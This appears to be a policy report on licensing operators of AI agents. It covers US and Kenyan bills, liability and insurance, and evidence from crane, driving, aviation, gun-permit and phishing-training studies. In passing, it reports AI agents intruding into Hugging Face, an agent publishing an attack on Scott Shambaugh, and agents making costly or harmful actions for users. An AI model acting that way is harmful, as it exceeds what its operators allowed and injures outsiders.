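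To get a certificate of an agent's autonomy level, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent never exceeds the level claimed. The outside body, perhaps a government agency or a nonprofit, would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. In one possible test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it completes enough of them, it counts as level five. Otherwise the testers give it increasing help, first approving its actions, then advising it, until it succeeds. The less help it needs, the higher its level. Other developers and agents could read the certificate, so a bank might refuse to deal with any agent above level four.

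But how well a limit of level four works depends on the person who gives the approvals. The essay itself points out that an agent that can make money alone and one that can do so after a simple approval pose similar risks. A certificate also becomes invalid when the agent gets a new tool or moves to a new setting, and the developer then has to renew it. At the hardware chain, the engineer might give the stock-ordering agent access to the bank account without the developer knowing. If the chain had to apply for the new certificate instead, the system would start to look like authorization of the deployer.

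Other proposals would license the developer. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the advocacy group ControlAI, calls for three licenses. A developer would need one to train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A data center would need one if it could do more than 10¹⁷ calculations a second. Running nonstop at that speed, a data center would take about three years to reach the training threshold, so this license would cover many data centers too slow to train the largest models in a reasonable time. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would also need a license, but approval would be automatic unless they made the model significantly more capable. It is unclear whether giving the model access to a bank account would count as making it significantly more capable.

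Several bills in the US Congress also focus on developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, and *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a fourth.

| Bill | What it would control | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent verification organizations |
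| FRONTIER Act | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards | Independent verification organizations |
| SAFE AI Act | Models would have to meet government standards, and the government could block their release | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Labs would need a permit for "advanced" AI work | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

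Another draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). None of these bills has passed. California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most powerful models, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

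### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on July 21, 2026, is the bill that comes closest to regulating ordinary agents. It covers agents that shop, post or manage accounts for consumers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Warner cited an intrusion that month by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A companion bill would require the government to test the most advanced models before release, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

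The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would place most duties on two groups. Large online platforms, defined as those with more than 50 million American customers, would have to let a user's chosen agent act on the same terms as the user. Companies that offer agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, before their agents could use this access.

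Under the June draft, the FTC could let companies self-certify when they register, but it or an approved certifier would have to evaluate each registration within 180 days. Agents would have to act with ordinary care, keep records of their actions, and avoid profiting at the user's expense. Users couldn't waive these protections. The FTC could remove a company from the register, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. A developer would have no duties merely for training the model inside someone else's agent.

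Most users would only have to authorize their agent. But the June draft also counts anyone who runs an agent on their own behalf as a "provider", so an accountant who built one to buy office supplies from a large online store would have to register with the FTC, though without taking an exam. The bill's main purpose is competition between platforms, but it would apply the registration described at the start of this report to some individual operators.

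The AI AGENT Act would change who decides which agents can enter a website. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes a case in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an agent that used customers' accounts. The court provisionally barred the agent, rejecting the argument that it automatically had its user's permission to be there. That order is on hold during an appeal. Under the bill, a platform would generally have to admit registered agents, though it could still exclude those that repeatedly helped with fraud.

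Senator Warner's bill is still before a Senate committee. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) doubts that anyone can yet meet all its requirements, because developers can't reliably explain why an agent did what it did. The bill's specific duties also protect users far more than outsiders. They would help someone whose shopping agent secretly favored one store, but would do little for Scott Shambaugh, who was attacked by someone else's agent.

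Defenders of operator licensing reply that product controls can't determine how people use a sound product. *The AI Driver's Licence* makes this point about deliberate misuse, but it also applies to carelessness. A developer can make an agent ask before it pays a new supplier, but the owner of the furniture-rental firm can turn that check off. Product rules could forbid developers to offer that option, but this would restrict experts with good reason to turn the check off, along with beginners.

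### Making operators pay for harm

Most risky activities need no license. People may generally keep a large dog or cut down a tree in their garden, but they have to pay if they carelessly hurt someone. Supporters of liability would treat running an agent the same way. Operators know better than an examiner what their own agents can access, and the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to use that knowledge.

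Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), a classic paper in the economics of law, explains when liability works better than safety rules. Liability has the advantage when the people creating a risk understand it better than a regulator does. It also tends to be cheaper to run, since courts get involved only after harm occurs. Safety rules work better when those people couldn't pay for the harm they might cause, or might escape a lawsuit.

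American law already holds people to much of what their AI agents do. Baker McKenzie explains that under the E-SIGN Act of 2000, no one can reject a contract solely because software made it, as long as the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." If an accountant's agent orders forty laptops instead of four, the accountant can't cancel the order just by blaming the software. A court could still ask whether the accountant had authorized such a purchase or had led the seller to believe it was authorized.

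Those questions come from agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another. These rules don't fit AI agents neatly. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the standard definition, in which one person agrees that another may act on their behalf and under their control. Software isn't a person, and a court can't discipline it as an employer disciplines staff. Desai and Riedl would instead use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to prevent. For example, a store's ordering system could reject any purchase by an agent above a set amount.

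The AI AGENT Act doesn't specify whether the user, the seller, the platform or the agent's provider bears the loss when an agent makes a costly mistake. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for a good hotel in New York and gets a much more expensive one than expected.

When an agent injures a stranger, there is usually no contract to interpret. In 2025 California barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie notes that they can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether others share the blame. If the Australian gym user had been in California, blaming the agent's autonomy would not have been a defense, but arguing that the harm was unforeseeable might have worked. The law therefore stops well short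 of making operators liable for everything their agents do.

Liability is weakest when the operator has little money. Take again the operator with $40,000 whose agent could do $2 million of damage, and suppose the chance of this is 10% without a certain precaution. The precaution would be worth up to $200,000 to society. But if victims find and sue such operators half the time, the operator's expected loss is $2,000 (0.1 × 0.5 × $40,000). An operator who cared only about money would spend no more than that on the precaution.

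Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap. Victims could collect more than the operator owns, and an insurer could charge less to operators who kept backups and capped their agents' spending. But insurers would have to set prices from a few years of claims involving models that change every few months. Insurers generally don't cover deliberate harm, and one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. Compulsory insurance also brings back a kind of advance permission, since insurers can turn applicants away.

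Lawsuits and insurance don't help much when nobody can find the operator. Shambaugh, for example, couldn't easily have sued someone whose name nobody knew. But a person who hides from lawsuits may also run an agent without a license, so anonymous attackers are a problem for licensing too.

Some harm is also too large for anyone to repay. If an agent helped someone start an epidemic, no insurance policy would cover the losses, and money wouldn't bring back the dead. Only safeguards that work beforehand would help. That justifies regulation in advance, but not necessarily an operator's exam, which the person planning the epidemic could pass or ignore. Blocking a dangerous model wouldn't require that person's cooperation. The SAFE AI Act would combine regulation in advance with liability, since Hashim and colleagues report that it would also make developers liable for their models' unintended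 actions against outsiders. Large developers can pay far more than most operators.

### What licenses cost

American states often license different jobs, which makes it easier to measure the effects of licensing. In *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, Blair and Chung (2019) compared places on either side of state borders, where workers face similar labor markets but different licensing laws. They found that licensing reduced the number of people in an occupation by 17% to 27% on average.

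Fewer competitors usually means higher prices. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), Kleiner, Marier and colleagues studied states that let nurse practitioners do more without a doctor's supervision. Using insurance claims, they estimated that stricter rules raised the price of a routine child checkup by 3% to 16%. They found no sign that these rules reduced infant mortality or the cost of malpractice insurance.

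In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2023) estimated that licensing destroyed about 12% of the total benefit that workers and customers got from an occupation. They compared occupations that some states license and others don't. Customers valued licensed work more highly, but this made up for only about 80% of the price increase. The 12% estimate also accounts for workers' higher wages and the cost of their training.

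Licensing can also save lives. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) compared American states and cities that began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that requiring a license reduced deaths among mothers by about 6% to 7%. Midwifery probably suited licensing unusually well, because basic hygiene was easy to teach, mistakes could kill, and a pregnant woman had little way to judge a midwife's training.

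These results don't transfer directly to AI agents. Most of the studies concern people who sell a service and may need months or years of training, while *The AI Driver's Licence* proposes five to twelve hours of study. A requirement that short should keep out far fewer people. The studies also mainly count benefits to workers and customers, whereas an operator license is mainly meant to protect strangers. A license could look wasteful by Kleiner and Soltas's measure and still be worthwhile if it prevented enough harm to strangers.

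Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), by a former chairman of the FCC, makes a different economic argument, that licenses enrich the companies that hold them. Broadcasters received licenses in return for taking on public duties, such as promoting a diversity of voices. Protected by these licenses, they became rich and influential, and over time they persuaded the government to weaken or drop many of the duties. According to the article, the same would happen if the government licensed only the largest AI developers. It recommends standards of behavior for all AI providers, enforced by a new federal agency.

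The Brookings argument is weaker against an operator's exam. The airwaves have room for only a limited number of broadcasters, so each broadcast license keeps someone else out, but the FCC also issues amateur radio licenses, which anyone who passes the test can get. The argument is stronger against authorizing deployers, because the fixed costs of compliance favor large firms, and strongest against the developer licenses that some opponents of operator licensing would prefer.

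Some people would object even to a free, easy exam, because they think using software should never require the state's permission. People use agents to do research, write and organize politically, and a government that can withdraw permission could use that power against its critics. Goodman has a related worry, that the AI AGENT Act's registration requirement may assume more independence than the FTC now has, since the Supreme Court in 2026 upheld the president's authority to fire commissioners of independent agencies.

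Defenders of licensing can reply that drivers generally need a license only on public roads. Similarly, a license required only for agents that act on outsiders without approval would leave people free to use agents for reading, drafting and analysis. But it would cover agents that publish articles, like the one that attacked Shambaugh, and publishing is where harm is hardest to separate from free speech.

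### Kenya's attempt to license practitioners

In November 2023 Fred Sagwe petitioned Kenya's National Assembly, on behalf of the Robotics Society of Kenya, for a law establishing a professional society to regulate robotics and AI. *The Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023* defines "practitioners" as any individual or entity involved in the field, which is broad enough to include many operators.

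TechCabal's *Kenya's AI and robotics bill proposes a $6,250 fine for unregistered entities* (2024) reported that unlicensed businesses could face a $6,250 fine, up to two years in prison, or both, but Techpoint Africa pointed out that the bill contained neither penalty. By then the proposal was already unpopular. WeeTracker's *Kenya's Attempt To Control AI Has Not Gone Down Well* (2024) describes IT professionals, including a delegation from the American Chamber of Commerce, urging Parliament to reject it.

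Opponents of licensing have fought a similar proposal in Kenya. A bill to license IT practitioners, with a university degree among its requirements, failed in 2016, 2018 and 2020, according to JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* (2022). Parliament passed it in 2022 and sent it to the president for signature.

Mzalendo, a site that tracks Kenya's parliament, now lists the robotics petition as concluded on its page *Enactment of the Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill,2023* (2023). A separate AI bill from 2026 focuses on systems rather than practitioners. The Standard's *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI* reports that the bill would classify AI by risk and set duties for high-risk systems. An AI commissioner would audit systems and monitor those on the market, according to EY (2026).

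A society within the trade asked for the license, as often happens. Existing practitioners may sincerely want higher standards, but they also gain when newcomers find it harder to compete. A government that gets such a request needs a way to judge it on its merits.

### Colorado's test for a new license

Before Colorado's legislature considers licensing an occupation, a state department must conduct a "sunrise review." The department must determine whether unregulated work clearly endangers the public, in a way that is easy to recognize and not remote. It must also determine whether the public needs, and can reasonably expect to benefit from, an assurance that practitioners are competent, both at the start and later. Finally, it must consider whether other means could protect the public adequately at lower cost.

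The Colorado Department of Regulatory Agencies' *Crane Operators* (2005) applied these questions to a crane certification committee's proposal to license operators. To get a state license, operators would have needed a private certificate, renewed every five years. The department advised the legislature to reject the proposal.

It agreed that cranes could endanger the public, as when one toppled onto a Denver highway and injured three people, but it found no conclusive evidence that licensing would reduce the danger. The committee's list of accidents didn't show which operators had certificates, and the one study that concluded compulsory training had reduced deaths, from Ontario, hadn't ruled out other explanations. The proposal was also weak on enforcement. It would have fined uncertified operators $1,000 but gave the department no power to demand evidence and made no provision for inspections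 or for disciplining operators between renewals.

On the third question, the department preferred to wait for a new federal rule, which would cost Colorado nothing. Montana had budgeted $105,638 for its crane program in 2006, or about $67 for each of its 1,584 license holders. New Mexico spent $125,626 in 2005 and had only 50 license holders, roughly $2,500 each. Most of its operators had left the licensing system because the law exempted anyone whose employer provided 16 hours of classroom training. New Mexico had no inspectors and hadn't disciplined anyone in five years.

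The same questions give a similar result for AI agents.

| Question | Crane operators in 2005 | People who run AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Does unlicensed work clearly endanger the public? | Yes | Yes, if the agent can act on outsiders without approval; otherwise usually not |
| Would the public benefit from tested competence? | No conclusive evidence | No direct evidence |
| Is there a cheaper way to protect the public? | Yes, a planned federal rule | Perhaps, but many of the alternatives are still only bills |

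Shambaugh's case and the canceled gym place show that agents can hurt outsiders. The first question, however, excludes harm that is "remote or dependent upon tenuous argument". A state could count fraudulent payments and deleted records, but would find it harder to count a catastrophe that hasn't happened. This would bias the review against precautions for the largest risks.

A license for agents would most likely fail on the second question. Nobody has compared licensed operators of AI agents with unlicensed ones, because no such license exists. Colorado lacked this kind of evidence for cranes too, even though thirteen states had already passed licensing laws, because hardly anyone had studied the results. Defenders can fairly object that this standard would rule out the first license for any new technology. A state could gather the evidence by first licensing a small group, such as people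 who run agents for paying clients, and comparing their incidents with those of similar operators elsewhere.

Starting small would also avoid the trouble California had when its crane requirement took effect in June 2005. Fewer than 2,000 of an estimated 12,000 to 20,000 operators were fully certified by then, and many had assumed the state would extend the deadline. The department reported a minor disruption to construction, but a deadline for everyone who runs agents could leave far more people uncertified. At Montana's cost of $67 per operator, licensing 500,000 operators would cost about $33 million a year in 2006 prices, not counting study time.

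Colorado's answer to the third question depended on the department's report that federal officials expected to adopt the crane rule within two to three years and then phase it in. OSHA adopted it in 2010, and certification became compulsory only in 2018, thirteen years after the review. A state that rejected a license for AI agents because Congress might soon regulate developers would also be relying on a forecast. Hashim and colleagues note that even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures wouldn't take effect for another 18 months.

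## Does qualifying operators reduce accidents?

Colorado decided against licensing crane operators in 2005, partly because hardly anyone had checked whether such licenses prevented accidents. Researchers have since studied the question for cranes, cars, aircraft and guns, and have run large trials of security training in offices. There is no license for AI agents to study, so evidence from these fields is the best guide to the yardstick's third factor, effect, which is the fraction of the harm from operators' failings that a license removes.

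A license might reduce that harm by teaching people skills, by screening out those likely to cause trouble, or by limiting what beginners may do until they have practiced. The evidence for these three methods differs so much that a single verdict on licensing would be misleading. Limits on beginners have a good record, but training alone has a poor one. Screening seems to work in some fields but not others, and researchers still dispute the most favorable results.

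### Crane certificates

California has required certificates for operators of mobile and tower cranes since June 1, 2005. State safety officials compared accidents in the three years before that date with those in the three years after, and NCCCO (2008), the nonprofit that certifies operators, published the results. Deaths fell from 10 to 2, and injury cases from 30 to 13.

Luck alone rarely produces such a split. If the risk had stayed the same, each of the 12 deaths would have been as likely to fall in one period as in the other, like a coin toss. The chance of two or fewer falling in the later period would then be 79 in 4,096, or about 2%. The same calculation for the 43 injury cases gives less than 1%.

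This calculation only addresses whether the drop was luck, and other things could have caused it. California's building boom was ending by 2007, so cranes may have worked fewer hours, which nobody measured. The officials also didn't compare California with a state that had no such rule. The coin-toss comparison assumes that each death was a separate event, so if one accident killed several people, luck is a more plausible explanation than the 2% suggests. NCCCO, whose executive director credited certification for the drop, had an interest in publicizing the figures.

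Two details fit poorly with the idea that the exam saved lives. First, most of California's operators were still not fully certified when the "after" period began. Second, the biggest improvement was in injuries from loads striking people, which fell from 18 to 3, while injuries from overturned cranes, which the exam should have done the most to prevent, went from 5 to 6. Overturning killed one person in each period. The written test covers load charts and ground conditions, which matter largely because they keep a crane from tipping over. With numbers this small, though, the pattern may be due to chance.

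*Certification in Crane Operations*, published in August 2026 by the National Safety Council, an American safety nonprofit, covers a longer period. It counts crane deaths in US construction from 1997 to 2024, leaving out two years for which the government withheld the data. Deaths averaged about 36 a year up to 2010, when OSHA adopted its certification rule, and 17.4 a year afterwards. A simple before-and-after comparison like California's would suggest that the rule halved deaths.

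But deaths had already been falling by about 4% a year. The midpoints of the two periods are 14 years apart, and a steady 4% decline over 14 years removes more than 40% of deaths without any help from a new rule. The researchers therefore used an interrupted time series, a method that fits the existing trend and then looks for a break from it. They found no statistically significant break in 2010, or in 2018, when OSHA completed the rule. (The national trend doesn't explain California's figures so easily. Over three years it would have cut deaths there by about 11%, not 80%.)

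Certification may still have helped despite the missing break, because twenty-six yearly totals can show only a large change. Certificates had also been spreading since 1996 through state laws, insurers and construction contracts, so the federal rule partly required what many operators already had. The National Safety Council concludes that the long decline is consistent with a gradual benefit from certification, among other improvements, but it is equally consistent with the other improvements having caused all of it.

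The National Safety Council's *NSC, NCCCO Foundation Release Report on Role of Certification in Crane Safety* (2026) acknowledges that the certifier's own charitable foundation paid for the study. This makes the absence of a clear effect more believable, since the funder would presumably have preferred to find one. It is also a reason for caution about the study's survey, in which 85% of respondents agreed that certification helps reduce near misses, incidents and delays. The researchers sent the survey to about 42,500 people on NCCCO's mailing list of certificate holders and also promoted it elsewhere, but used only 376 responses. Certificate holders are not neutral judges of certification's value, because they have paid and studied for it.

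The survey is more useful on what operators learn. After certification, 73% felt more confident with load charts, while 61% felt more confident about handling loads safely. Newer operators reported larger gains than experienced ones. Exams seem to improve knowledge that can be written down more than they improve judgment, although the survey measured confidence rather than skill.

Earlier studies also leave the question open. In Ontario, crane deaths fell by nearly 81% over a 34-year period that included the introduction of compulsory training and licensing. But the crane death rate in American construction also fell, by 71% between 1997 and 2024, with no detectable sudden change when the federal rule took effect. A 2016 evaluation of that rule, summarized by the National Safety Council, found fewer crushing accidents and fewer people being hit, but no significant change in crane accidents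 overall. Among American electricians, stricter state licensing between 1992 and 2007 had no systematic link to deaths or injuries at work.

The national trend also complicates OSHA's reason for requiring certificates. In *Appendix A*, a set of excerpts from the 2018 rule, OSHA again cites the apparent failure of the old duty on employers. Deaths were falling by 4% a year while that duty was in force, though voluntary certificates may have helped.

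Many crane deaths are beyond an operator's control. In *Crane-Related Deaths in Construction and Recommendations for Their Prevention*, McCann and Gittleman examined 632 deaths between 1992 and 2006. Thirty-six people died under falling booms during dismantling, which is usually the job of a separate crew. Even a perfect operator exam would barely affect such deaths, so a count of all crane deaths would understate how much the exam improved operators. McCann and Gittleman still recommended certifying operators and testing the workers who attach loads and give signals.

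### Teaching people to drive

Driving offers much better evidence, because crashes are common and researchers have been able to assign training at random. *Is driver education contributing towards road safety?* (Akbari, Lankarani and colleagues, 2021) brought together seven reviews of driver education. Training improved people's knowledge and driving performance and slightly reduced traffic offenses, but there was no good evidence that it reduced crashes or injuries.

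The table compares the main trials of training with graduated licensing, which lets new drivers onto the road in stages. The graduated licensing figures come from a Cochrane review, *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011).

| Program | Evidence | Change in crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver education in schools | 3 randomized trials | 3% more (plausible range: 2% fewer to 8% more) |
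| Courses for people who already have a license | 21 randomized trials | 2% fewer (plausible range: 4% fewer to 1% more) |
| Lessons with an instructor in DeKalb County, Georgia | 1 randomized trial | 13.1% fewer in the first six months, with no lasting benefit |
| Graduated licensing for 16-year-olds | 5 before-and-after studies | 15.5% fewer in the first year (median; results ran from 8% to 27%) |

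The ranges for the first two programs are narrow enough to make a large benefit very unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

Training can improve driving without reducing crashes, partly because a driving test measures what people can do when they are trying, while crashes depend on what they do when they are late, tired or showing off. Courses also get teenagers licensed sooner, and someone who starts driving at 16 instead of 17 has an extra year in which to crash, at the most dangerous age. The UK government's *Novice driver research findings* describes earlier licensing as the typical way well-meant education does harm, and reports that improvements in attitudes tend to fade within months.

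RealistSec's plan to reward license holders with less restricted AI models carries a similar risk.

The DeKalb trial is the best evidence on the other side. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the trial's 13.1% drop came in the first six months, when new drivers are most likely to crash. Even a temporary benefit is worth having during that period. The trial dates from 1983, before mobile phones and graduated licensing, so Walshe and colleagues are running a new one in Pennsylvania.

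A planned trial will divide about a thousand learner drivers into three equal groups. One group will get six hours of lessons with a professional instructor. The second will take a two-hour online course on spotting hazards and paying attention, and the third a two-hour online course on car maintenance and seat belts, which shouldn't affect how anyone drives. A phone app will then record how often each new driver brakes hard. The researchers expect the hazard course to reduce risky driving more than the lessons do, because it concentrates on the mistakes that cause most early crashes. They should finish collecting the main data in December 2027. If they are right, the result would lend some support to licensing operators of AI agents after a few hours of online study.

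In Ohio, license applicants under 18 must complete 24 hours of classes, eight hours with an instructor and 50 hours of practice, and must hold a learner's permit for six months. None of this applies to applicants 18 or older. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) followed all 136,643 people under 25 who first took the state's road test in 2018. In their first two months with a license, 16-year-olds had 26.0 crashes per thousand drivers and 18-year-olds had 40.6. After adjustment for neighborhood income and test results, the younger group's rate was still 27% lower.

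That result is striking because younger drivers are normally more dangerous. But Ohio's younger drivers also face limits on their driving after they pass, and people who wait until 18 may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how often they can borrow a car. The study supports the licensing program as a whole but doesn't show that the lessons themselves helped.

It also contains a little evidence that exams can work as a screen. For each time a person had failed the road test before passing, their crash rate was 11% higher in the first two months and 8% higher over the whole year. Failing the test therefore somewhat predicts risk, even though nearly everyone eventually passes. An examiner could use that information to keep people who fail repeatedly under restrictions for longer.

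### Limiting what new drivers may do

Graduated licensing usually begins with a long period of supervised practice. New drivers may then drive alone, but not late at night or with a car full of friends, and receive a full license later. Russell and colleagues found 34 studies of such programs in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, all of which reported fewer crashes. Among 16-year-olds, crashes that caused injuries fell by a median of 21% in the first year. The studies were not randomized trials, but such consistent results from so many places are hard to attribute to chance or a single outside cause.

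The reductions are measured per teenager, including those who don't drive, and much of the benefit comes from less driving. *Promoting transportation safety in adolescence*, the plan for a trial of a program for parents and teenagers, attributes the success of graduated licensing mainly to teenagers getting licenses later and having fewer opportunities to crash. The benefit also shrinks with age, from a 22% reduction at 16 to 6% at 17 and nothing at 18, in pooled results from 11 US states and one Canadian province. If the restrictions had made people permanently better drivers, some of the benefit should have lasted after the restrictions ended.

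The crashes that teenagers avoid at 16 are still a real benefit, but the restrictions also prevent some trips. The benefit doesn't depend on making people start driving later, either. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* describes a preliminary evaluation from Queensland, where people begin driving at an older age, that linked stricter rules to a 13% fall in new drivers' fatal and serious crashes and a 4% fall in all their crashes.

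It is less clear which restrictions matter most. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, tried to separate their effects in its *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (2015), which used 14 studies. The best result was for limiting drivers to one teenage passenger, which was associated with 20% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds carrying passengers. A ban on driving after midnight had no reliable effect on nighttime crashes, and neither did permit periods of up to six months. Programs that made drivers keep a clean record before advancing saw 21% fewer crashes at age 16 and 15% fewer at 17, but they had other restrictions too, so NHTSA couldn't tell how much of the drop came from the clean-record rule.

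Changes to cars and roads have often reduced crashes more than driver training has. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* (Fisa, Musukuma and colleagues, 2022) covers 35 reviews of road safety measures. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, reduced single-vehicle crashes by 49%. Replacing an ordinary junction with a roundabout prevented 30% to 50% of crashes there. Police checkpoints for drunk drivers cut crashes by 17%. The paper found no evidence that courses taken after getting a license have any benefit. Opponents of operator licensing can fairly cite the figures for stability control and roundabouts, since neither requires drivers to learn much.

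### Pilots' health and flying hours

Medical checks on pilots are a form of screening, and in 2017 the United States relaxed them for many private pilots. Under the new system, BasicMed, a pilot sees an ordinary doctor every four years and takes an online course, instead of regularly seeing an FAA-approved doctor. The FAA compared pilots under the two systems through the end of 2019 and told Congress that it had found no difference in accident risk, according to AVweb's *FAA Report Says BasicMed Hasn’t Raised Accident Risk*.

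This was a fairly weak test of screening, because BasicMed pilots must have held a regular medical certificate at some time since 2006, so the FAA had already excluded many of the least healthy. *Aeromedical hazard comparison of FAA medically certified third-class and medically uncertified pilots* (Ricaurte, Mills and colleagues, 2016) compared pilots who had no valid certificate with certified pilots, using medical records, autopsies and drug tests from 467 pilots in accidents. An indirect indicator of medical risk was found in 59% of the uncertified pilots and 25% of the certified ones.

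The two findings are compatible. Screening can produce a healthier group of pilots without preventing many accidents if illness causes few of them. A license for AI agents could fail in the same way, by reliably excluding people with an undesirable trait that seldom leads to harm.

The 1,500-hour rule raised the minimum flying experience for new airline first officers, who once needed as few as 250 hours, according to AirlineGeeks' *The 1,500-Hour Rule Explained* (2025). Congress ordered higher standards after a Colgan Air crash killed 50 people near Buffalo in 2009, and the new minimum took effect in 2013. In *How the 1500 Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* (2026), the pilots' union ALPA compares accidents before and after the change and says the rule "has saved lives."

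Between the Colgan crash and a midair collision over Washington in January 2025, no American passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person on board. But the first four of those years came before the rule took effect. The law that produced the rule also led to new limits on pilots' working hours and better training for stalls, and any of these could have helped. ALPA's members also gain when fewer people can qualify to compete for their jobs.

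Critics reply that the rule wouldn't have prevented the crashes that prompted it. *Flight Hours Rule Fails to Address Safety*, from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, reports that in each of three regional airline crashes caused mainly by pilot error, including Colgan's, both pilots had well over 1,500 hours. Of 50 major American airline accidents between 1991 and 2010, only two involved a first officer with less than 1,500 hours, and investigators didn't list the pilots' performance as a cause of either.

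These figures can't show whether inexperience made accidents more likely unless we also know how many first officers in that period had so few hours. If 4% did, their 4% share of accidents is consistent with hours making no difference. If only 1% did, inexperienced first officers were four times as likely to be in an accident.

The Air Current, an aviation news site, judges that there isn't much evidence linking flight hours to accidents and probably never will be. It suggests that the rule may have helped indirectly by making pilots more willing to resist commercial pressure. *Pilot Source Study 2018* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2020) collected 9,776 records of newly hired pilots at five regional airlines, but it examined their performance in airline training rather than their accidents. Airline accidents are now so rare that researchers have to use substitute measures like this.

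The debate over pilot hours suggests that hours would be a poor way to qualify AI agent operators, since an operator could leave an agent running for 1,500 hours and learn nothing. Even for pilots, the kind of practice seems to matter. Graduates of approved aviation degree programs, who can qualify with 1,000 hours, tend to do well in airline training.

### Permits to buy a gun

Gun permits rely on screening more than on skill, and the best-known studies of them report large benefits. In 1995 Connecticut began to require a permit to buy a handgun. Applicants had to go to the police in person, pass a background check and take at least eight hours of safety training, and the minimum age rose from 18 to 21.

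Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Connecticut's Permit-to-Purchase Handgun Law and Homicides*, estimated that the law cut gun homicides by 40% over its first ten years. They compared Connecticut with a "synthetic" Connecticut, a weighted mixture of other states whose gun homicides had closely followed Connecticut's before the law, and took the difference afterwards as the law's effect. Homicides without guns showed no similar drop, as one would expect if the permit requirement was responsible.

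Missouri did the reverse, repealing its permit law in 2007. *Purchaser Licensing, Point-of-Sale Background Check Laws, and Firearm Homicide and Suicide in 4 US States* (McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, 2020) estimated that gun homicides then rose by 47%. Using data up to 2017, it also estimated that Connecticut's law reduced gun homicides by 28%.

The two estimates for Connecticut show how much the result depends on the method. Both compared Connecticut with a weighted mix of other states, but they covered different years. In the earlier study, the mix was mostly Rhode Island, a small state, so a few bad years there could make Connecticut's law look better than it was. Missouri widened people's right to use deadly force in self-defense in the same year it dropped its permit requirement, which makes the effect of the permit change harder to isolate. One state that adopted a permit requirement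 and one that dropped it are a weak basis for an exact number, although it helps that gun homicides moved in the expected direction both times.

McCourt and colleagues also studied Maryland and Pennsylvania, which had extended background checks to more handgun sales but did not require a permit at the time, and found no fall in gun homicides there. This is hard to reconcile with the 15% drop from background checks that *The AI Driver's Licence* cites. One explanation is that the check alone does little, and that applying to the police in person deters people who buy guns for criminals or on impulse. If so, a quick online check of an AI user's identity would copy the less useful part of the permit system.

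These results don't show whether Connecticut's safety course contributed anything. A course in handling a gun safely might prevent accidents but would not obviously prevent murders, so the drop in homicides is better evidence for the screening and the hurdle of getting a permit. This distinction matters for AI agents because people can use them for deliberate attacks as well as cause harm by mistake. But officials screening gun permit applicants can check police records of violence, and there is no comparable record of people who have misused agents.

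### Training office workers to spot fraud

Many employers already require training in computer security, the nearest field to AI agents, and researchers can test that training on thousands of people at once. Most of this research concerns phishing, in which an attacker sends a message to trick someone into clicking a link or giving away a password. In the usual method, the employer sends harmless fake phishing emails and shows a short lesson to anyone who falls for one.

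Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a randomized trial with more than 19,500 employees of a large hospital system in San Diego. Over eight months, the employees received ten simulated phishing emails. Trained employees fell for them less often than untrained ones, but the difference was under two percentage points. The content of the email mattered far more. Less than 2% of people fell for some of the emails, while about 31% fell for the most tempting one.

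One cause was that hardly anybody read the lessons. In most cases people spent less than a minute on the training page, and many closed it immediately. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fall for later emails, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. A license could make everyone finish the course, but the hospital's compulsory annual training suggests that this would not solve the problem. Employees who had taken that training recently did no better than those who had taken it many months before.

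Other large trials had similar results. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm and found that training had no significant effect on how often people clicked or reported the emails. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that people who were offered a lesson after clicking became more likely to fall for later emails. Perhaps they took the lesson as a sign that the company was protecting them.

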